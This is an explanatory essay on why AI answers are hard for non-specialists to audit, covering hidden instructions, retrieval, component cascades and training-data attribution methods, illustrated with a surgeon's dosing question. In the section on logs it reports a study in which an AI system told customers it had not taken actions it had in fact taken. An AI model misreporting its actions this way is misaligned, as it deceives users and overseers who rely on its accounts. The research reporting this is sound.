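# Why AI systems are hard for non-specialists to audit, and the problem of tracing where their conclusions come from

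## What auditing an AI answer involves and which parts of the system produce it

An audit of an AI answer is a structured check of the answer, or of the system that produced it, against a stated standard by someone who can report a failure. Large language models, which are programs trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next word, now answer questions for doctors, lawyers and financial analysts. Most of these people are non-specialists, meaning they have no training in machine learning, though they may be experts in their own field. To audit an answer fully, they would need its provenance, the record of where a claim came from and what happened to it on the way. That record is spread across several programs and companies, and nobody ever recorded parts of it.

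Suppose a surgeon has a patient with failing kidneys who needs a blood thinner after a hip operation. She asks an AI assistant which drug to give and at what dose. Seconds later she gets a fluent paragraph that names both and cites a guideline and two trials.

Questions like hers are now routine. The number of American clinicians using OpenEvidence, a medical question-answering service, rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*, a summary of an October 2026 paper in *JAMA*. TechTarget's *AI-based clinical intelligence is all the rage. But who is using it?* reports that about 70% of surgeons' queries concerned non-surgical topics, and that three of the study's co-authors work for OpenEvidence.

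### From the question to the screen

The stack is everything that produces the surgeon's answer, and a component is any part of the stack that someone can change or replace. One company may control several components, or nearly all of them.

| Component | Who controls it | What the surgeon sees |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Model developer | Broad categories, if she looks them up |
| Model | Model developer | Perhaps its name |
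| Instructions | Model developer and app company | Her own question |
| Document search | App company or a supplier | The sources the answer cites |
| Tools, such as calculators | App company or a supplier | Sometimes a note that one ran |
| Filters | Model developer and app company | Usually nothing, unless one blocks the answer |
| Interface | App company | The finished page |

The model receives other messages along with her question. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's public account of how its models should behave, describes a conversation as a list of messages from different sources. OpenAI writes system messages, the app's developer writes developer messages, the user types user messages, and programs such as search engines return tool messages. Users may not know that the system and developer messages exist, and developers may not know about OpenAI's system messages. A company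 selling a medical app may therefore not know every instruction given to the model in its product.

Such instructions can matter clinically. The programmer Simon Willison tracks the ones Anthropic publishes for its Claude apps. In *Claude's new system prompt really doesn't want to reproduce song lyrics*, Willison (2026) found that the version for Claude Fable 5.1 has a new instruction to keep disclaimers and caveats brief. The Claude apps are consumer products, but a doctor using a similar product could not tell whether a warning about kidney function was missing because of the medical evidence or because of an instruction about style. Anthropic also discloses only part of the text. Its *System prompts* gives one core version, which runs in some chats with web search off. The company does not publish the versions that run with web search on, which would shape an answer with web citations.

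The system then searches a collection of documents, selects passages and gives them to the model together with the question. Engineers call this method retrieval-augmented generation, and OpenEvidence uses it. *Reference quality of OpenEvidence across five medical specialties* (Lotan, Omar and colleagues, 2026) examined all 4,979 citations that OpenEvidence returned to 150 prompts and confirmed none as fabricated. The surgeon can therefore be fairly confident that her three papers exist. Lotan and colleagues did not test whether the papers support the claims, which is a separate problem with its own error rates.

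It is harder to find out how the search chose those three papers. According to OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT for Clinicians*, this version of its assistant for American clinicians gives the title, journal, authors and date of each source, and automatically selects which sources to use for a given prompt. *ChatGPT for Clinicians next cab off the rank*, an article in the trade publication The Medical Republic, reported that OpenAI did not say at launch how it had picked its "trusted medical sources". If the search ranked a trial with the opposite result fortieth, the surgeon would see no sign of it on the screen.

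The model then writes the text one piece of a word at a time. Many models first write out intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought. OpenAI hides this reasoning from users and developers, though it may show them a summary, partly because the reasoning may contain material that breaks the company's content rules and partly for competitive reasons. Along the way, the model may call a tool, such as a dosing calculator. The system adds the result to the conversation as another message and runs the model again.

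Other software may rewrite the question before all this or block part of the reply afterwards. *Tracing the Data Trail* (Hohensinner, Mutlu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 95 publications, calls these steps grey zones because a given system may or may not include them. When a conversation grows too long for the model to process, ChatGPT drops part of it, and the user may not notice. If the surgeon mentioned the failing kidneys forty messages ago, she cannot be sure that the model still had that fact when it produced the dose.

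Last, the interface determines which information stands out. OpenEvidence (2026) launched a display that grades the published evidence under each answer and advertised it as grading "the Evidence, Not the Answers". A high grade means that the cited trials were strong, but the surgeon can't tell from it whether the paragraph reports them correctly.

### How text becomes weights

The model is the component that nobody can simply read. It consists of a very large set of numbers, the weights, and code that computes with them. Training sets those numbers. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of completing "Instead of turning left, she turned ___." Early in training the guesses are close to random. After each batch of text, the training program measures how far the guesses were from the real next words and shifts the weights slightly, so that the real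 words become more likely. In its simplest form, one step is

w_new = w_old − η · g

where w stands for the weights, η is a small step size, and g is the gradient, the direction in which the average error over the batch rises fastest.

That formula keeps no record of which texts changed the weights. Because g is an average, the contributions of individual texts merge before they reach the weights. It also depends on the current weights, which every earlier batch has shaped, so the same kidney guideline would push the model differently in the first week of training than in the last. Each new value then overwrites the old one. The final weights are a running total of an enormous number of updates, and nobody can read the documents off that total, just as nobody can read a year's purchases off a bank balance. By default, as Hohensinner and colleagues put it, the weights do not link back to the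 training data. Researchers can try to estimate the links afterwards, but no file records them.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, trained hundreds of small models and found that they could store about 3.6 bits per weight. The paper also mentions a model with 8 billion weights, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). If the same figure holds at that size, which the paper did not measure directly, the model could store about 29 billion bits. That is one bit, a single yes or no, for every 520 tokens, so most of the detail in the training text would have to be lost. Morris and colleagues also found that once a model's capacity is full, it shifts from memorizing particular texts to learning patterns that many texts share.

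OpenAI's statement that its models keep no copies of their training data is roughly right for most text but too strong as a general rule. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) recovered thousands of words of a Harry Potter novel, nearly verbatim, from every commercial model it tested. A common drug dose appears in a great many texts, so a model probably did not learn it from any single document.

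### Four questions an auditor may ask

Someone who sets out to audit the surgeon's answer could be asking any of these:

- Which data taught the model this?
- Which documents did the system use this time?
- What steps led from the question to the answer?
- Is the answer right?

People easily confuse checking whether an AI's answer is supported with tracing what produced it, and the research vocabulary adds to the confusion. Worledge, Shen and colleagues (2023) point out in *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* that two separate fields use the word "attribution". One looks for sources that support an output (corroborative attribution), and the other looks for training texts that caused it (contributive attribution). The paper's running example is the diameter of the Moon. A NASA fact sheet corroborates the answer of 3,475 kilometres, but it may not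 have been in the training data, and finding it does little to explain why the model produced that number.

The same split applies to documents the system has just retrieved. *ContextCite* (2024), which presents a method for finding the passages that caused a statement, gives the example of a source that the model misread. In the surgeon's case, one of her two trials excluded patients with kidney failure, but the model applied its dose to them anyway. A search for the cause of the model's sentence finds that trial, while a search for support finds nothing. Both results are correct, but if the surgeon learns only that the system used the trial, she knows the source and still has the wrong dose.

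A correct answer can also come from an unreliable process, which makes it weaker evidence that the next answer will be correct. Suppose the model reproduced the dose from its weights, which reflect an old guideline, and the search supplied the current guideline as a citation. If the two editions agree on this drug, the answer is right and the citation supports it. For a drug whose guideline has changed, the same process produces a mistake. *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a related problem with training, in which a model can produce the right outputs for unintended reasons and then behave differently than intended in new situations.

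A full list of steps also wouldn't settle whether the dose is correct, since flawless arithmetic on an outdated kidney test still gives the wrong dose. A list of the training data could show that the old guideline was available to the model, but not that it influenced today's reply.

### One answer or the whole system

Unlike the surgeon, a hospital deciding whether to buy the assistant needs to know how it performs over thousands of questions. Before releasing ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI had physician advisers test 6,924 conversations, and it told Optometry Times (2026) that they rated 99.6% of responses safe and accurate. That figure is useful to the hospital, but about four responses in a thousand still failed, and nothing on the surgeon's screen marks such failures. OpenEvidence, a different product, handled roughly 28 million queries in June 2026, based on the *JAMA* study's averages.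 At that volume, the same failure rate would mean about 110,000 bad answers a month.

Auditing one answer, however carefully, reveals little about the system. Models respond with some randomness, so the same question can get a different reply an hour later. The system's components also change. Willison found that Anthropic had twice updated the instructions for its Opus 4 model without giving it a new version number, so a hospital's test results may describe a configuration that is no longer in use.

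### Secrecy, complexity and the reader's training

In 2016 the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three kinds of opacity in algorithms, and *The Tyranny of Data?* (2016) pairs them with remedies. The first is deliberate secrecy by companies, which want to protect their intellectual property and have an interest in resisting disclosure. The second comes from the reader's lack of technical skill, and education or independent advisers could reduce it. The third comes from methods that are hard for anyone to interpret, including deep learning, and the main remedy is a simpler model that may be less accurate.

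Researchers disagree about how much weight each kind of opacity deserves. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, argue that people often overstate the technical kind. Companies and agencies justify secrecy by citing trade secrets or the fear that applicants will game the system, but these claims can also hide bias or poor work. The two law professors argue that even when an algorithm is inscrutable, a company could disclose its error rates, characteristics of its training data and the main design choices. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) instead emphasizes complexity. It treats opacity as inherent in the mathematics of these systems and argues that even full access to the weights may not reveal what produced a specific output.

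These positions conflict less than they seem to, because Cofone and Strandburg are right about most of the system's components and the complexity argument is right about the model. The instructions, the list of documents that the search covers and most of the filters are ordinary text or software, which a company could show to an auditor now. Public information about training data shows how limited disclosure currently is. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes public, partner, user and synthetic data amounting to "trillions of tokens" but names no particular source. After complete disclosure, only the weights would remain unreadable, although the way the components affect one another is a further difficulty.

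Lack of training only partly explains why readers struggle to audit an AI answer. *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) says that even people competent to understand a model in principle may be unable to do so because it has too many connections. Kimi K2, a Chinese model from 2025, has a trillion weights. Reading them at one per second would take more than 31,000 years, and a single weight means almost nothing on its own. A machine-learning engineer in the surgeon's place would see the same paragraph and the same three citations. Experts in evidence can also be shut out. UBC Wiki's *Open Evidence* quotes the medical librarian Michelle Kraft, who could not get into OpenEvidence to assess its sources or search because she lacks the identification number that American clinicians hold.

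### Why experts can judge the conclusion and not its origin

A surgeon can check an AI system's treatment recommendation without knowing anything about the software, because the kidneys, drugs and trials it concerns exist outside the system. "I usually click through to the referenced papers," the emergency physician Kassel Galaty told NBC News, in remarks carried by Mint's *OpenEvidence becomes go-to AI assistant for nearly 65% of US doctors*. A financial analyst can likewise check a profit figure against the company's annual report. But knowing accountancy does not help the analyst find out whether the model took the figure from that report, from last year's edition as reflected in its weights, or from a faulty spreadsheet tool. That depends on what ran for a few seconds on the AI provider's servers.

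Even judging the conclusion is less reliable outside one's own field, where many of these questions fall. An orthopaedic surgeon can read the trial and still miss the exclusion criterion that a kidney specialist would look for first.

One might object that doctors have always relied on colleagues whose brains they cannot inspect. Legge (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, draws the usual contrast that people can explain their reasoning when asked and AI systems largely cannot. Nick Chater, a behavioural scientist, and Simon Myers, a mathematical geneticist, doubt that people can. In an essay for Warwick Business School, they cite decades of psychology research in which people invent plausible reasons after the fact, with no access to what drove their choice. They argue that we cope by cross-examining each other, and that we could do the same with AI by changing an assumption, asking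 again and looking for contradictions.

This is sensible advice for deciding whether an answer is right. If the surgeon changes the patient's kidney function from failing to normal and the recommended dose stays the same, she has reason to doubt the dose. The advice helps much less with tracing where an answer came from. Chater and Myers warn that a model's justification may bear no reliable relation to the computation that produced the original output, and that a system could pass every such check and still be unreliable. If the surgeon asks the assistant where the dose came from, the reply is another generated answer, and she knows no more about the dose's origin than before.

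## Conceptual analysis: why checking each part does not check the whole

Even if every company behind the surgeon's assistant disclosed everything, and the search, the model, the instructions and the filters each passed a separate audit, the assistant could still fail. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) measured how often language models gave harmful answers with and without retrieved documents. Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, counted as safe on its own. With a document search attached, it gave harmful answers far more often, even when the documents it received were harmless. An inspector who checked the model and those documents separately would have passed both. Indira Saravanan (2026), in *RAG-Safety-Bench*, ran a similar comparison on five open models and found that harmless documents had this effect on only some of them, so a result for one model may not hold for another.

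Engineers call a system like this tightly coupled. Changing one component changes how the others behave, so nobody can judge any of them alone.

### Fixed interfaces and learned behaviour

Ordinary software avoids much of this problem by design. Engineers build it in layers that exchange data through interfaces, which are written rules for what goes in and what must come out. A dosing calculator, for example, might take a patient's weight and creatinine level (a blood measure of kidney function) and return a dose in milligrams. A tester can run it on data for a thousand invented patients, compare the results with the dosing formula, and certify it without knowing which program will use it. Ordinary programs have hidden dependencies too, but the tester at least has a specification to test against.

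In *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google explained that machine learning lacks this protection because people use it in exactly those cases where they cannot write the desired behaviour down as rules. Nobody has a formula, for example, for a good answer to a clinical question. So a tester can only compare the model's output with examples, and those examples assume particular inputs.

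The paper drew a principle from this, "Changing Anything Changes Everything". A shift in the values of one input may change how the model uses all its other inputs, and so may a change to the training settings or the choice of data.

A small calculation shows the effect. Let y be a risk score that is exactly x1 + x2, where x1 and x2 are two blood measures of kidney function. Each has an average of zero and a variance of one, and the correlation between them is 0.8. A model trained on both learns a weight of 1 for each. Then the laboratory stops running the second test, so the developer drops x2 and retrains. The best weight on x1 is now its covariance with y divided by its own variance:

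w = Cov(x1, x1 + x2) / Var(x1) = (1 + 0.8) / 1 = 1.8

Although nobody changed x1 itself, its weight has risen from 1 to 1.8 because x1 now also stands in for the missing measure. The new model is still good, explaining 90% of the variation in risk, but an auditor's earlier certification that each unit of x1 adds one point of risk does not apply to it. If the developer then sells the model to a hospital where the two measures are unrelated, 1.8 is too high and the best weight is 1 again.

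This example applies only when a model is retrained, and nobody retrains the language model when a medical app company changes its document search. Sculley and colleagues described a second way for a change in one part of a system to affect another, which needs no retraining. If a laboratory machine has read slightly high for years and a model has learned to allow for it, repairing the machine makes the model's predictions wrong. Language models add a third way because they process the instructions, the documents and the question as one text, and any part of that text can affect what the model does with the rest.

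The slogan is too strong if taken literally. If x1 and x2 were uncorrelated, dropping x2 would have left the weight on x1 at exactly 1, so how much really changes has to be measured.

### The cascade

Sculley and colleagues wrote mainly about systems inside a single company, but today several companies often supply the components. In *AI Supply Chains*, Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025) contrast Lego bricks, which keep their shape and colour when someone takes a Lego build apart, with a blended soup. They formally define non-modularity to mean that different production histories can lead to a final component with the same behaviour, so nobody can infer the history from the behaviour. The weight of 1.8 is a small example, because a risk score that depended on x1 alone, with a true weight of 1.8, would have produced the same retrained model.

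Neumann and Singh (2026) give the fullest version of this argument in *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects*. They argue that auditors mostly examine either the model in isolation or the finished application, and miss what happens in between. They give three reasons why this middle part is hard to examine. The first is non-modularity. Components influence each other through loops, conditions and repeated calls, so a fault may come from a combination of components, which they illustrate with the borrowed analogy of a soup that tastes off because of how its ingredients combine. The second is opacity, because each company usually sees only the components it manages. The third is dynamism, because the set of components can change from one question to the next. A moderation service's verdict may decide which program runs afterwards, and an AI agent, a system that selects its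 own tools as it works, may assemble a new chain of components for every task.

Neumann and Singh distinguish five types of transformation that components perform on a model or its data. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the surgeon's assistant.

| Transformation | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentative | Adds information or abilities | The search supplies a guideline and two trials |
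| Behavioural | Changes how the model processes information | An instruction tells the model to keep caveats brief |
| End-user contextual | Brings in facts about the user | A saved note identifies her as an orthopaedic surgeon |
| Restrictive | Removes or suppresses content | A filter deletes part of the reply |
| Presentational | Changes format or layout | The app shortens a paragraph to one line |

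The component cascade is the way these effects build on each other. One transformation can amplify, weaken or cancel another. In the surgeon's case, each component might do what its maker intended and still remove information the surgeon needs. The search might find a trial that excluded patients with kidney failure, the model might omit that exclusion to keep the answer brief, and the app might cut what remained to a drug and a number.

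Neumann and Singh give the example of a company chatbot that offers employees mental health support. An employee writes, "I'm feeling overwhelmed." A database adds the person's recent messages about deadlines and late-night work. An outside AI service analyses all of these messages together and classifies them as a mental health crisis. In response, the system brings in a crisis plan, an open-weight model (one whose weights anyone can download) writes a therapeutic reply to fit the plan, and the system files a formal report. Testing the database, the classifier and the model separately might well reveal nothing wrong, even though together they turned a remark about a stressful day into a high-priority case.

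The example is invented, and *Caught in the Cascade* (2025), an earlier version of the argument by the same two researchers, concedes that escalation may sometimes be the right outcome. This doesn't weaken the argument, because to decide whether the report was justified, the employer has to know whether the employee's words or the late-night messages triggered it. Neither testing the model nor reading the final report would settle that.

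The stakeholder cascade is the same chain, described in terms of who controls each link. The model developer, the app company and the user can each weaken or override what another has done without knowing it. *Caught in the Cascade* describes a physician whose question passes through a privacy filter, a program that standardizes medical terms and a document search before it reaches the model. Each may alter the question, and the physician may not know about any of them. Hopkins and colleagues note that when a supplier changes its component, a company further down the chain may be unable to undo the effect by changing its own part of the system, even if it is legally responsible for the result.

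Neumann and Singh call unintended failures "inevitable" once components interact in ways that no single party can observe. Their reasoning shows that such failures are possible and would be hard to trace, but not how common they are.

### How large the interactions are

Researchers have begun to measure this. An interaction is whatever remains of a result after adding up the separate effects of the components. For two components, the formula in *Compound Prompt Constraints in LLM Code Generation* (2026) comes to

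interaction = actual score − (baseline + effect of A alone + effect of B alone)

If interactions were always zero, testing components one at a time would be enough.

The effect of changing one part of a system can depend on the other parts. *CAFE* (Lukassen, Weisser and colleagues, 2026) tested all 18 combinations of three search settings, three models and a dummy final step that could be on or off. A separate model graded the answers to 50 questions from 0 to 2. Without search, the smallest model averaged 0.36 and the largest 1.13. With the best search setting, they averaged 1.59 and 1.78. Search therefore added 1.23 points for the small model but only 0.65 for the large one. Some of this difference is a ceiling effect, since adding the small model's gain to the large model's score without search predicts 2.36, which is above the maximum grade. An analysis that treated the grades as ordered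 categories found the same pattern.

A larger experiment on document search had mixed results. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality*, Levy, Shlomov and Choshen (2026) combined three improvements that were together predicted to raise the system's score for ranking relevant documents by 47%. The actual gain was 17%, apparently in part because two of the improvements overlapped. But the score for how well the documents supported the final answer rose by 32%, close to the predicted 28%. For this second measure, interactions between pairs of components explained less of the variation than the one-fifth minimum the team had set in advance.

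Other studies swap the whole harness, the software around a model that controls what it sees, which tools it can use and who checks its actions. Huyut (2026), in *The Harness Is the Model*, tested four models in a simulated bank whose rules paraphrase EU law. One model handled 93.6% of cases correctly when a second copy of itself reviewed its actions, the best result of the four models. When it had to search for the bank's policy, it handled 82.1% correctly, the worst of the four. Another model's results barely changed across five harnesses. The evidence that harness effects differ between models is only suggestive, because the test for an interaction narrowly missed the usual significance threshold (p = 0.07).

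*MedicalHarness* (Wang, Zhao and Ding, 2026) provides the closest medical evidence. It tested five models in five harnesses on 107 tasks, such as calculating risk scores and finding a dose in a long patient history. The choice of model accounted for 58% of the variation in scores, the harness for 12%, the interaction between the two for 12%, and differences between repeated runs for 18%.

Several studies report a much smaller effect from the harness. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (2026), the range of differences between models was 5.2 times as wide as the range between harnesses. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a benchmark on which one model's scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses, while the scores of twelve models in one harness spanned 16.8 points. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) attributes about 1% of the variance to the interaction between model and harness.

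Such figures depend heavily on which models the researchers include. On the patient-history tasks, Wang and colleagues found that changing the harness moved scores less than changing the model across all five models, but more when they counted only three. Averages can also hide the cases that matter most to an auditor. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) reports average safety of 75.9% for models on their own and about 75% in two kinds of harness. A third kind, which splits a task into pieces and merges the results, lowered the average to 68.6% and, for some models, cut accuracy on a test of truthfulness by up to 38 points. Together, the studies suggest that the model usually matters most and that interactions between model and harness are modest on average but occasionally severe. An auditor still has to run a particular pairing to find out whether its interaction is modest or severe.

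### 729 systems and 13 tests

If six components of the surgeon's assistant each have three possible settings, such as three models or three search methods, there are 3⁶ = 729 possible complete systems. An auditor who starts from a standard setup and varies one component at a time tests 1 + 6 × 2 = 13 of them. None of these 13 systems differs from the standard in more than one component, so the tests cannot reveal interactions between components. Testing every pair of changes takes another 60 systems and still misses any problem that appears only when at least three components change.

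Each system must also be tested with many questions. If OpenAI's physician advisers had spread their 6,924 test conversations over 729 systems, each system would have received fewer than ten. Running all 30,720 combinations in the experiment by Levy and colleagues would have cost roughly $600,000 in model fees alone. Statisticians know how to choose an informative subset, and the team planned 242 runs but completed 167, too few to estimate every pairwise interaction directly.

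A hospital could test just the one system it buys, but an update that leaves the version number unchanged, like those Willison found, replaces that system with another of the 729. Even without an update, adding documents can change which search design performs best. In Levy and colleagues' tests, the design that led with 5,000 and 15,000 documents had lost its lead by 25,000, and at 200,000 another design scored 13.7% higher.

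### Two faults and one error

Tight coupling also makes it hard to assign blame. Suppose the surgeon's wrong dose had two causes. The search put forward a trial that excluded patients with kidney failure, and an instruction to be brief led the model to leave out that exclusion. If the search had put forward a trial that included these patients, there would have been no exclusion to omit. The surgeon would also have read the warning if the model had not been told to be brief.

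The error disappears if either the search supplier corrects A or the app company corrects B. The usual test of a cause is whether the outcome would have happened without it. By that test, each fault is wholly responsible, so the blame adds up to 200%. Each company can truthfully say that the other could have prevented the error.

The reverse case may be worse for an auditor. If A and B are each enough to cause the error, removing either one alone changes nothing, so both appear harmless. The Shapley value, a formula from game theory for dividing credit or blame, averages what each fault contributes over every order of adding them. It gives each fault half the blame in both cases. But one repair is enough when the error requires both faults, while the hospital needs both repairs when either fault can cause it, so even a fair division of blame doesn't show what to fix.

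*Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses a captioning program that described a photograph as "A blender sitting on top of a cake". The object detector had reported, with low confidence, a blender that was not there. The language component turned the list of objects into an implausible sentence, which the program chose even though it ranked only 108th of 500 candidates. Every component contributed to the error. *When Agents Fail* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of reported software issues in which some failures occurred only when a particular behaviour of the model combined with a particular feature of the harness.

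Even careful reviewers struggle to identify a single cause of a failure. In *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) re-examined 29 failed runs in which earlier annotators had marked one decisive step, and judged the label uncertain in 14. They also found that several repairs could each rescue the same failed task, as in the example of the two faults. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) had already concluded that engineers must try repairs in combination to detect entangled faults, and that repairing one component can lower the quality of the whole. The number of combinations to try grows quickly, as in the example of the 729 systems.

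### Separable components, logs, open weights and whole-system tests

Many components are separable, and Neumann and Singh accept that some are. The dosing calculator returns the same dose for the same inputs whichever model calls it. In the experiment by Lukassen and colleagues, the dummy step made no detectable difference with any search or model. Some faults can also be traced to a single component. In every harness, the models in Huyut's bank mishandled about a third of the cases on withdrawing from a loan, which depended mainly on counting 14 days. Having a copy of the model review the work did not help with these cases, plausibly because the copy made the same mistake.

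Component tests are therefore worth running, but an auditor learns that a component is separable only by testing it in combination with others, and the finding may not hold under new conditions. *PROMPT* (2026), a study of instructions for clinical AI, found that in a synthetic task one rule produced all the measurable effect and a second block of instructions added nothing. A further test showed that removing the second block could help or hurt, depending on the task and on whether the rule was present. Similarly, even if a calculator works correctly, the model may give it the wrong patient's creatinine.

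Reviewers can learn more from logs, the records that software keeps of each step, than from the conversation alone. Logs can show which documents the system received, which tool ran and what it returned. In an exploratory analysis, Huyut found that in 26% of rule violations, the system told the customer it had not taken an action that it had just taken. A reviewer who read only the conversation would have wrongly recorded these cases as correct refusals.

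A log records the order of events, but identifying a cause requires knowing what would have happened otherwise. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 90 studies and concluded that detailed logs do not necessarily provide sufficient evidence. In the surgeon's case, an auditor could read a perfect log of the trial, the instruction and the wrong dose without learning whether both faults were necessary for the error. To find out, someone has to change a step and run the system again. Ma and colleagues did this with failed agent runs and could confirm or rule out 30% to 60% of the suspected causes. A hospital usually cannot re-run someone else's system, and each supplier can re-run only its own part.

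Open weights let an auditor study a model's internal workings and keep an exact copy that cannot change without notice. But Neumann and Singh argue that the software around an open model may remain closed. All four models in Huyut's study and all five in *MedicalHarness* had open weights, but the researchers still had to run each model in each harness to learn how it would perform.

A hospital could test the finished assistant instead of its components, just as doctors prescribe some drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, because trials showed that they work. A test of the whole system covers every interaction that occurs during the test, whether or not anyone can name it. This is the right test for deciding whether to buy the assistant, and no set of component tests can replace it. Neumann and Singh themselves want audits of interactions to complement existing evaluations.

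Testing the whole system can miss failures on rare routes through it. Suppose one question in a thousand comes at the end of a long conversation, after the app has dropped the patient's kidney history, and the calculator runs without it. A realistic sample of 6,924 conversations would include about seven such cases. Even if all seven answers were right, the true failure rate on that route could be as high as 35%, at the usual 95% confidence level. A service with OpenEvidence's traffic would get about 28,000 such questions a month.

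The comparison with drugs also becomes less apt over time, because an assistant may change after approval, while a pill keeps its formula. And when an assistant fails a test, the score alone doesn't show why. Neumann and Singh observe that audits of finished applications may detect the effect of a cascade without being able to identify its cause. The hospital can reject the product or report the failure to the app company, which may need its search supplier and model developer to find out what went wrong.

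## Computational tests: tracing an answer to the training data

Suppose the hospital reports the surgeon's wrong dose, and the model's developer suspects an outdated kidney guideline in the training data. The most direct check is to delete the guideline, train the model again from scratch with everything else unchanged, and put the surgeon's question to both versions. This is leave-one-out retraining, which Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, treat as the gold standard. In symbols,

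effect of z = f(w_without) − f(w)

where z is the deleted example, w stands for the weights after normal training, w_without for the weights after training without z, and f for whatever the developer wants to measure, such as the probability that the model gives this dose.

Nobody can afford this test for a large model. A corpus of 15 trillion tokens holds about 15 billion documents if documents average 1,000 tokens, so testing each one would take 15 billion training runs. Testing even a single document takes a full run, and several would be safer, because chance in training makes two runs on identical data produce somewhat different models. Researchers do retrain small models. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) trained 270 of them with different groups of sentences removed, but each had 67 million weights, less than a hundredth the size of an 8-billion-weight model.

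The test can also miss a source whose content is repeated elsewhere in the training data, and more money would not fix this. If a thousand other pages repeat the old dose, deleting one guideline changes nothing, so the guideline looks harmless. This is the earlier problem of two faults that are each enough to cause an error, but with a thousand faults.

### Estimating the effect without retraining

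Influence functions replace retraining with a calculation. The idea comes from 1970s statistics, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought it to neural networks in 2017. The version below follows *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026).

In its ideal form, training finds the weights w that make the average loss as small as possible. Write L(z, w) for the loss on example z, meaning how badly a model with weights w predicts it, and N for the number of examples. Now give one example z a little extra importance, ε:

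(1/N) · [sum of L over all N examples] + ε · L(z, w)

With ε = 0 this is ordinary training. With ε = −1/N the extra term cancels z's own share of the average, which amounts to deleting z. At the minimum, the slope of the whole expression is zero. If ε changes slightly, w must shift to keep the slope at zero, and differentiating that condition gives

H · (dw/dε) + g = 0, so dw/dε = −H⁻¹ · g

Here g is a gradient, as in the earlier training formula, but of the loss on z alone. H is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives that describes how the slope of the average loss changes as the weights change, and H⁻¹ is its inverse. Multiplying by ε = −1/N gives the estimate for deletion:

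w_without ≈ w + (1/N) · H⁻¹ · g

To get the effect on an answer, let q be the gradient of f, which measures how fast f changes with each weight:

effect of z ≈ (1/N) · q · H⁻¹ · g

For example, a model might use a single weight w to predict each of the numbers 2, 4 and 9, with the loss (x − w)² for each number x. The best w is their mean, 5. Deleting 9 and retraining changes w to 3, the mean of 2 and 4.

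For the estimate, the gradient of the loss on 9 is −2 × (9 − 5) = −8. The second derivative of the average loss is 2, so H⁻¹ is ½. The formula then gives 5 + (1/3) × ½ × (−8) = 3.67. The estimated change is in the right direction but only two-thirds as large as the true change.

The estimate falls short because the formula uses the curvature of the full data set, but deleting 9 removes a third of that curvature. Using the reduced curvature, 4/3 instead of 2, gives an answer of exactly 3. For a mean of N numbers, the estimate is always (N − 1)/N of the true change, or 99.9% with 1,000 numbers. If this were the only source of error, influence functions would be nearly exact for language models.

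### Why large networks break the formula

A model with 8 billion weights has a Hessian with 64 quintillion entries, far too many to store, let alone invert, so every practical method approximates it. A more serious problem is that the derivation requires a single stable minimum and a Hessian that has an inverse. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, point out that neural networks have neither, so practitioners add a correction term to keep the calculation stable.

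The formula also does not account for the order of training. In a toy network, Lee and colleagues found that the example "dog" helped the network learn about "sparrow" while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered that learning later, when it was separating mammals from birds. Retraining without "dog" showed a similar pattern. A single influence score for all of training cannot show that an example's effect changed from helpful to harmful.

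One family of methods avoids some of these assumptions by following the training run step by step. In *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) compared estimates from these methods with real retraining, in which they left an example out of one update and continued the run. They scored the match with a rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. For GPT-2, an older small model, a standard estimate scored between 0.37 and 0.48. Much of the error arose because the standard method assumes a simpler training algorithm than the one developers use. Correcting this raised the scores to between 0.73 and 0.84. For Llama 3.2-1B, a model with about a billion weights, the corrected scores ranged from 0.28 to 0.67, with the highest at the lowest learning rate, where each step changes the model least.

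Luo and colleagues ran a harsher check on four models with 1 to 7 billion weights. They used influence functions to find the fine-tuning examples that should most affect whether a model declines to answer unanswerable questions, then deleted or doubled the weight of 2.5% of the data and retrained. The results were unstable, no better than the unmodified baseline, and sometimes went in the opposite direction from the prediction. Yet when the team kept the same questions and rewrote the responses, behaviour shifted strongly, and by more than when they rewrote random examples. So the scores had found examples that mattered, but had not correctly predicted what removing them would do. (Removing 2.5% of the data is a much bigger change than the tiny one in the derivation, which may explain part of the failure.)

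Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, judge three approximations more favourably, based on tests with GPT-2-type models that they trained on between 68 million and 5.6 billion tokens. The examples that the approximations identified as influential were, on average, relevant to the output, though they did not always contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question.

### Cheaper methods and what each can show

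Several other methods cost less than a full influence calculation. They differ in whether they estimate a cause at all.

| Method | What it computes | Cause or resemblance | What it requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out retraining | Difference between models trained with and without an example | Cause, measured | Corpus and a training run per example |
| Influence function | Predicted effect of changing an example's importance | Cause, estimated | Weights, corpus, approximate Hessian |
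| Gradient similarity | Whether the example and the answer push the weights the same way | Cause, roughly estimated | Weights and corpus |
| Bidirectional gradients | How training on the answer changes the loss on each example | Cause, roughly estimated | Weights and two passes over the corpus |
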